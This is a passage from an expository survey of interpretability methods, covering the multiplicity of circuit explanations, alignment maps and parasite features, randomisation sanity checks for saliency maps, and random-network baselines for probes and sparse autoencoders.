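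The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

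These counts depend on the tests used. The circuit test requires only the right output on ordinary inputs, which is the top row of the table above, and all three explanations passed it. Weak tests can't fully explain the counts, however, because the 159 mappings also passed a test with interventions. Other choices made the counts lower. In the comparison of sizes, the team skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network, and they never read a gate as spread over several neurons. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would settle which explanation to accept, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra node.

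### When any algorithm can be made to fit

In larger networks, single neurons rarely match the variables of an algorithm. Researchers therefore pass the activations through a reversible function, called an alignment map, carry out the interchange on the transformed values, and convert them back. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that these interchanges affect the network's output as they would the algorithm's. The map is usually a rotation, on the hypothesis that networks store information along directions in activation space.

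Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that some map then aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
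- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each input produces a distinct pattern of activations. A flexible enough map can identify the inputs from these patterns, compute the algorithm's answer and put the network into a state that produces that answer. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

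In their experiments, the effect also appeared where the theorem doesn't apply. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence about Juana and Kristi in which Kristi gives something away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so violate the theorem's fifth assumption.

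One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The same experiments give this some support. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex map was nearly perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. There is also evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

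Linear maps don't exclude false alignments either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after "the man next to the counter" and after "the woman next to the counter". They add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still exploit this neuron, as some invented numbers show. Let g be the new neuron's activation, −1 for the man and 1 for the woman. Let n be the activation that decides the verb. The model writes "are" when n is positive, and n is −0.5 in both sentences. Suppose the map treats the sum g + n as one variable and the difference g − n as another. In the man's sentence, the sum is −1.5 and the difference is −0.5. Replacing the sum with the woman's, which is 0.5, and keeping the difference gives g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model now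 writes "are".

The swap makes it look as if the model chooses between singular and plural by gender. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it links a direction that only registers a property to an unrelated direction that controls the output. By training linear maps, they found such features in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to the 2025 theorem differently. They relate it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if computation is defined loosely enough. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, since the map allows control of the network, but they deny that every such algorithm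 explains the network. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging sameness, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

The complex maps did badly by this standard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training sentences, its accuracy was low. Testing on new inputs is therefore a useful check, and it doesn't require deciding in advance whether networks store information linearly. But it may not expose every parasite feature. In the example above, the swap would work equally well on new sentences about men and women. Running the unaltered model exposes the feature, because that model still writes "is" after both.

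### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits many times and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers kept the extraction settings fixed for each model and varied how common the chosen words were in the training data. The ACDC algorithm extracted each circuit by removing connections that barely affected the output. Three runs per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control produced 75 circuits.

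The circuits had different connections but performed similarly. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. Yet a circuit from one run was about as accurate on data from another run in the same band as on its own. Connections that ACDC selected for only one band helped 81% to 97% as much on the other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect different mechanisms in those models. They conclude that ACDC picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones.

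*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analyst's choices in a study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The study combined options for seven choices, including how to score connections, what to replace ablated activations with, and how to measure success. All the options came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about which layers were responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread.

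Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, to late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Some of this reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers named, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

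Mahale also denies that these circuits are interchangeable. Any two of them agreed on 60% of examples about whether the answer was right, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015. It is defined as

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A value near zero means that knowing where one circuit fails says almost nothing about where another will.

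The two studies disagree partly because they varied different things. Changing word frequencies while keeping the method fixed is a mild disturbance, whereas changing the method produces circuits of very different size and quality. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, so disagreement among them doesn't show that several good explanations fit the same network. Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

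The studies also mean different things by "interchangeable". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* relies mainly on average accuracy and on swaps of activations between frequency bands. It reports that circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But those circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The reported agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and circuits can be interchangeable on average without failing on the same examples. The two studies used different tasks and models as well, and neither tested a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

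A strict enough criterion can sometimes single out one explanation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. They recorded the outputs of a set of heads on one prompt, inserted them while the model ran on another, and counted how often the model switched to the first prompt's answer. A set passed if this happened more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed at least three heads. In each of five models with the same design but different random starting weights, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed.

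The criterion is stricter than testing whether a circuit works alone. In the example with max(A, B), it would reject A and B separately, because inserting A's value from a scan without the watermark leaves B's signal in place. Only the pair would pass. However, the result identifies only which heads carry the answer at the last word, not what algorithm produces it. It also depends on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models needed three heads.

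He and colleagues mainly studied whether networks with the same behaviour work in the same way, and found that they often don't. Their GPT-2 models needed different numbers of attention heads, but all were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. In larger models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they statistically certified 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough". Such a claim is true if even one set of heads works, so certifying it doesn't show that the set is unique.

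### One true mechanism, or a model for a purpose

Much research on circuits assumes that a network has one true mechanism and that better evidence will find it, which is a form of scientific realism. The network does carry out one definite computation, which supports this view. In the example, "Only A carries the watermark's signal" is false, however well it predicts ordinary outputs, and two further ablations were enough to show this. The unique pairs of heads also suggest that some ties between explanations come from weak tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want a single explanation should require it to account for all of the network's states and give causal grounds for every part it leaves out.

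Realists face a difficulty because a complete description of the computation is the full list of weights, which explains nothing to a human reader. Any explanation has to omit most of that detail, and what it can safely omit depends on its purpose. Some rival explanations might also fit all possible evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two formulations of classical physics that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

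On the pragmatic view, an explanation is a model, and people should judge it by how well it answers their questions. Méloux and colleagues take this view in the *Dead Salmons* paper. They hold that a network has no single correct explanation, but that once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the error measure, the network determines which explanation does best. Someone who only wants to predict the scores of new scans can use circuit A, but an engineer who wants to disable the shortcut needs to know about circuit B. When the evidence fits several explanations, researchers should report that uncertainty, as clinical trials report confidence intervals.

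This view also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the questions beforehand. People often study a network's internals because they worry about behaviour nobody has thought to test, and an explanation that suits today's questions may fail to explain that behaviour. Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on new cases partly addresses this. A realist would add that the best reason to expect an explanation to hold in new cases is that it is true.

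The choice between realist and pragmatist views of explanation has affected a dispute about patching. Makelov and colleagues warned that patching can activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allows people to predict and control the network. According to Méloux and colleagues, clarifying what the explanation was for resolved the disagreement. Realists and pragmatists would often both run more interventions next. But if explanations remain tied after every question anyone cares about has been answered, realists think a fact is still missing, while pragmatists see nothing left to find out.

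### True reports and false ones

Non-uniqueness is a different problem from method error. Suppose one method returns circuit A for the watermark network and another returns circuit B. If each circuit is reported only as enough to reproduce the output, both reports are true and neither method needs repair. A reader who takes "A is enough" to mean that the network uses A and not B is mistaken. A parasite feature, by contrast, is a real error, because the claim that the model chooses "is" or "are" by gender is false.

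As with conflicting attributions, the disagreement alone doesn't show which problem is present, so researchers have to test what each report claims. If one fails, the method behind it produced a false report. If both pass, the next step is to find a question on which their predictions differ, such as what happens when A is set to zero. An engineer who disables A without first working out those predictions will see no change in the diagnosis. That could easily look like proof that the method was wrong about A, when B is still passing on the watermark's signal.

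## Randomisation tests for saliency maps

An engineer can check whether a method's output depends on the network at all before asking which of several valid explanations it has found. Some saliency maps hardly change when researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, so they can't show what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning in two tests, one that randomises the weights and one that randomises the labels in the training data.

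### Randomising the weights

To run the weight test, researchers compute a saliency map for an image, replace some or all of the model's weights with random values, compute the map again and measure how similar the two maps are. In the cascading version, they randomise the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact to see which layers the map depends on.

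Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a classifier of photographs from the ImageNet dataset, in 17 stages. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, which they trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Besides the plain gradient and integrated gradients, they tested these methods:

- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
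- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation works back from the output as the gradient does, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.
- GradCAM adds up the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weighting each grid by its average gradient, and drops negative totals.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

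"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two were Spearman's rank correlation, computed with the signs of the attributions and then with their absolute values. This correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of local edges in each map. As a check, the paper also compared random noise with the gradient maps for 50 images, and all four measures were close to zero.

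The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights became random, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset. The team also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from hand X-rays. After they randomised every weight, the map was virtually indistinguishable from the original.

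With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised many blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer who looks only at which pixels are bright would miss that many of their attributions have changed sign, so that evidence for a class now appears as evidence against it, or the reverse.

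### Training on shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design. Shuffling breaks any real connection between an image and its label, so the network can only memorise the training set. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

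Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still had positive scores over most of the digit. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many scores changed sign, but the digit's shape remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Unlike a network with random weights, a network trained on shuffled labels has learned to detect things in images, but it hasn't learned what they mean for the diagnosis. If an engineer retrained the network on shuffled pneumonia labels and the watermark stayed bright, the original map would be only weak evidence that the original network had linked the watermark to pneumonia. The new map could still be right about the retrained network, which might use the watermark to memorise particular scans.

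### Edges and the shape of the input

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It involves no training and no network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. It most resembled the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also failed the weight test. An object's edges often coincide with what people expect a classifier to use, so a viewer can easily accept a drawing of those edges as an explanation.

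A network's design alone can put edges into a saliency map, even if its weights are random. One very simple example is a network that slides a filter of nine random weights across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the weights applied to that pixel at positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the set of active positions changes, and so does the gradient.

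Methods that multiply the gradient by the input keep the picture's shape for a more direct reason. For example, the gradient of a linear network with four pixels, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, is the list of weights. With a black baseline, integrated gradients equals gradient times input for this network.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
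| Trained weights (gradient) | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Random weights (gradient) | 1 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| Trained gradient × input | 0 | 2 | −5 | 30 |
| Random gradient × input | 0 | −3 | 10 | 40 |

The two gradients have a rank correlation of 0. But after multiplication by the input, both maps are zero at the black pixel and have their largest value at the brightest one. The pixels have the same order by absolute value in both maps, so that correlation is 1. The correlation between the signed values is only 0.2, because pixels 2 and 3 have opposite signs in the two maps.

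Both rows of products are accurate, since they add up to the networks' outputs, 27 for the trained network and 47 for the random one. The maps look alike because a bright pixel contributes a lot under almost any weights. The weights do affect the result, but a picture of absolute values mostly shows the input. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the designers of integrated gradients, had already replied to an early version of the tests. They showed that the method passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs.

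### Whether the task can cause a failure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that even guided backpropagation may have failed the randomisation test because of the images. An MNIST image contains only one digit on a black background, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network does. If so, accurate maps for the two networks would look the same.

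In statistical terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use for the test. To remove its influence, Yona and Greenfeld average over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(task t | image x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map from a random network. If Λ(x) isn't zero, the map depends on the network.

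They then designed tasks on which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images. On an ordinary digit, the trained network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits. Maps from a network trained to identify the added shape highlighted the shape, and maps from one trained to identify the digit highlighted the digit. Finally, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. After training, the guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, whereas maps from a random network highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient also passed these tests.

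The evidence is example pictures rather than similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. They don't make its map of the hand X-ray trustworthy, since that map looked the same with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method whose output is independent of the network is useless for debugging, but they object that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods. For the pneumonia network, it is better to run the test on that network and its scans than to rely on a result from MNIST, because a scan contains both lungs and a watermark and so resembles the espresso and baboon more than a lone digit.

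### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. SSIM compares two patches A and B by the formula

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. When the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second fraction is close to zero. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent score on a test that rewards low similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise, so the plain gradient's good result may partly reflect this.

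A separate problem with the cascading test is that it randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the procedure. If a pixel has no effect on what those layers output, it can't affect the layers above, whatever their weights. A faithful method must give that pixel a score of zero before and after the randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomised. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups containing the same number of activations, with those in one group ten times as strong. Binder and colleagues proved that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map even when the upper layers are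 random.

Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a block of layers. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, and the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful saliency map should stay similar in that case, because the network's behaviour has partly stayed the same.

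Binder and colleagues checked the rankings against another test. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and tracked three networks' confidence. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, though it had ranked below them in the randomisation test. The conflict doesn't show which ranking is right. The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted patches, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and a map that merely outlines the object might do well because blurring the object would lower most classifiers' confidence. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to establish whether the weights affect a map, not to compare methods that pass.

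### Repairs and their limits

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared randomising a model's layers from the output down with randomising them from the input up. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as one layer was random. But the maps changed more when the team started at the input. Even guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual output-down order, changed more.

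Their smooth version of the test reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for little of it.

The efficient version does away with similarity measures. It sorts a map's values into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i, and reports the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

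(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The idea is that a random network should yield a less informative map, with its values spread over more bins. By this score, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. However, entropy does not depend on where the values are in the map. If randomisation moved a bright patch from the watermark to the lungs without changing any values, the score would be zero, even though the explanation would have changed completely.

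Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three versions were under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16 settings, but the best result was only 0.74 and some of the differences weren't significant. All ten attribution methods they tested responded at least somewhat to randomisation, so they all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. The order of the methods differed between the finer scores.

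### The tests in current use

Researchers still use the weight test widely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls for reporting at least one of the two randomisation tests. It also advises against basing strong claims about a network's reasoning solely on a method that is largely insensitive to the weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), however, cites the weight test's shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic.

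Recent results confirm that the outcome of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a map built into an image classifier. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests the map failed, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, even if their peaks are in different places.

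*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar conflict for LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide an image into patches of similar pixels and score each patch. On two networks, the maps from before and after full randomisation still had a HOG similarity of about 0.86, but their rank correlation was low. The patch boundaries come from the image, so they appear in both maps whatever the scores are.

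The test result also depends on how much of the network is random. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease classifiers, the rank correlation for GradCAM dropped to 0.39 once the output layer was random. For SmoothGrad it was still 0.81 when both the output layer and the block before it were random, and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 once blocks nearer the input were random too. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. But the blocks nearer the input were also trained, and randomising them changed the map greatly. The results fit Binder and colleagues' account at least as well, so SmoothGrad may have been reflecting learned features in the layers that were still intact.

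### What a pass or a fail means for one map

Suppose the engineer randomises every weight in the pneumonia network and the watermark stays as bright in the saliency map as before. The random network has learned no link between watermarks and pneumonia, so the method highlights the watermark even when there is no shortcut. The map is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, and the engineer should return to the estimate from before seeing it, which was 10% in the earlier calculation. The trained network may still rely on the watermark, but testing that requires other evidence, such as swapping the markers between scans, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

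This conclusion requires randomising the whole network, since a map that persists when only the top layers are randomised may reflect what the lower layers learned. The conclusion also concerns the watermark specifically, so the engineer should compare the watermark's own score, with its sign, over several sets of random weights. The overall correlation between two maps can be low even when the watermark is bright in both, or high because both trace the ribs.

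If the watermark goes dark instead, the bright patch depended at least partly on the network's weights. This doesn't show that the map highlights what the model used. The plain gradient also passes the test, yet it can give a score of zero to a feature that determined the output. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly under randomisation, but this result isn't enough to support its suggestion that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

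A saliency method can pass the randomisation test and still wrongly suggest that a network uses the watermark as a shortcut. A trained network might detect lettering in an early layer without using it for the diagnosis. A method that highlights whatever the early layers detect would show a bright watermark for this network and a dark one for a random network, so it would pass. Comparing with random weights can't reveal that the suggested shortcut is false, because the relevant comparison is with a trained network that ignores the watermark. To measure how often a method makes such mistakes, researchers need trained networks whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo and colleagues later used such networks to test explanations as debugging tools.

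## Random baselines for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Random baselines also work for methods that examine a network's internals. Probes and sparse autoencoders are themselves trained, so an impressive result may come from what the method learned instead of what the network learned. Researchers can randomise the network, the labels or part of the method, and each choice tests a different claim.

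### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a probe reads each word's part of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may represent parts of speech, or the activations may merely identify the word, with the probe memorising that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech in their data and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing about grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

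selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it for several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 neurons does almost as well on random ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to tell apart there.

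*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to this use of control tasks. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. This objection is reasonable because a probe must identify a word before it can assign the word's random tag, and the activations supply that information. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

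Researchers still use control tasks, and they can design the random labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than the shuffled control, so they had learned more than position. The average difference was 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model.

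### Testing a probe against random networks

Control tasks keep the trained network and change the labels. In the *Dead Salmons* paper, Méloux and colleagues instead kept the labels and gave BERT, a language model, random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen. Several principal components, the main directions in which the activations vary, also correlated with the labels at p < 0.05.

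The probe likely succeeds on new sentences because random weights preserve some information about the words in the input. A sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. Testing many components will also produce some correlations by luck, but that doesn't explain the probe's success on new sentences.

Their remedy is a hypothesis test. Researchers choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

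p = (1 + number of randomised networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, p = 5/101, or about 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A fifth would raise p to 6/101, or about 0.059. The numerator and denominator both include the trained network. If it were just another random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top five would be 5/101. The p-value is not the probability that the explanation is false.

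Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three tasks, with 20 randomised networks each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline of always guessing the commonest tag.
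- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, and these already held some geographical information. The trained model's final layers still did clearly better than the random ones.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer misses the 0.05 threshold if even one random network matches it. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing. Twenty networks are also too few to correct for checking many layers. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and a simple correction would require p to be at most 0.05/12 for each, which takes at least 239 random networks.

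### Information that is present but unused

Neither kind of baseline shows whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can extract properties a network merely carries along from its input.

Suppose a probe on the pneumonia network identifies the hospital with 99% accuracy, and a probe on a network with random weights does equally well. Then training wasn't needed to make the hospital readable, because the watermark was already in the image and random weights preserved it. The trained network may still base its diagnosis on the watermark, or may ignore it. If the probe does better on the trained network, training made the hospital easier to read, but the later layers may still ignore it. In either case, to find out whether the network uses the hospital information, the engineer has to change that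 information and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### SAEs trained on random language models

Researchers automate the description of SAE entries because there are tens of thousands of them, too many to read by hand. A language model reads passages on which an entry is active and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurement". A language model then uses the description to predict where the entry is active in other text. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the entry's automated interpretability score.

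Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
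- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every word's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The study scored 100 entries per SAE by the AUC for telling correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models. The scores also depended little on SAE quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with very small dictionaries reconstructed the activations much less well but scored about the same for interpretability.

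Random networks can produce SAE entries that are easy to describe because text is sparse: each passage contains only a few of the many possible words. If an activation is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few entries of z active, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with non-linear layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

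A second measure did separate the trained and random models. For each entry, they computed the entropy

H = −Σ p_w log p_w

where p_w is word w's share of the entry's total activation in its strongest examples. An entry that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 with base-2 logarithms. Entropy rose through the layers of trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It was generally lower in the random models, whose entries tended to respond to one or a few words, such as "papers" or "Fest".

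High entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained model from the control, which also had entries that responded to many different words, but for no describable reason. The trained model stood out because some of its high-entropy entries still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a rough proxy for abstractness, and it would miss a learned feature that concerns a single word.

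### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic data, for which they knew the right dictionary. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, which served as the true features, and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. They then measured how well each SAE rebuilt the data, using

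explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the data)

and how many true features lay close to the direction of some SAE entry.

When all the true features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK), even though their explained variance was about 0.67.

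In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can rebuild much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features, partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations. A watermark that appears on one scan in a thousand could easily be among the missing features.

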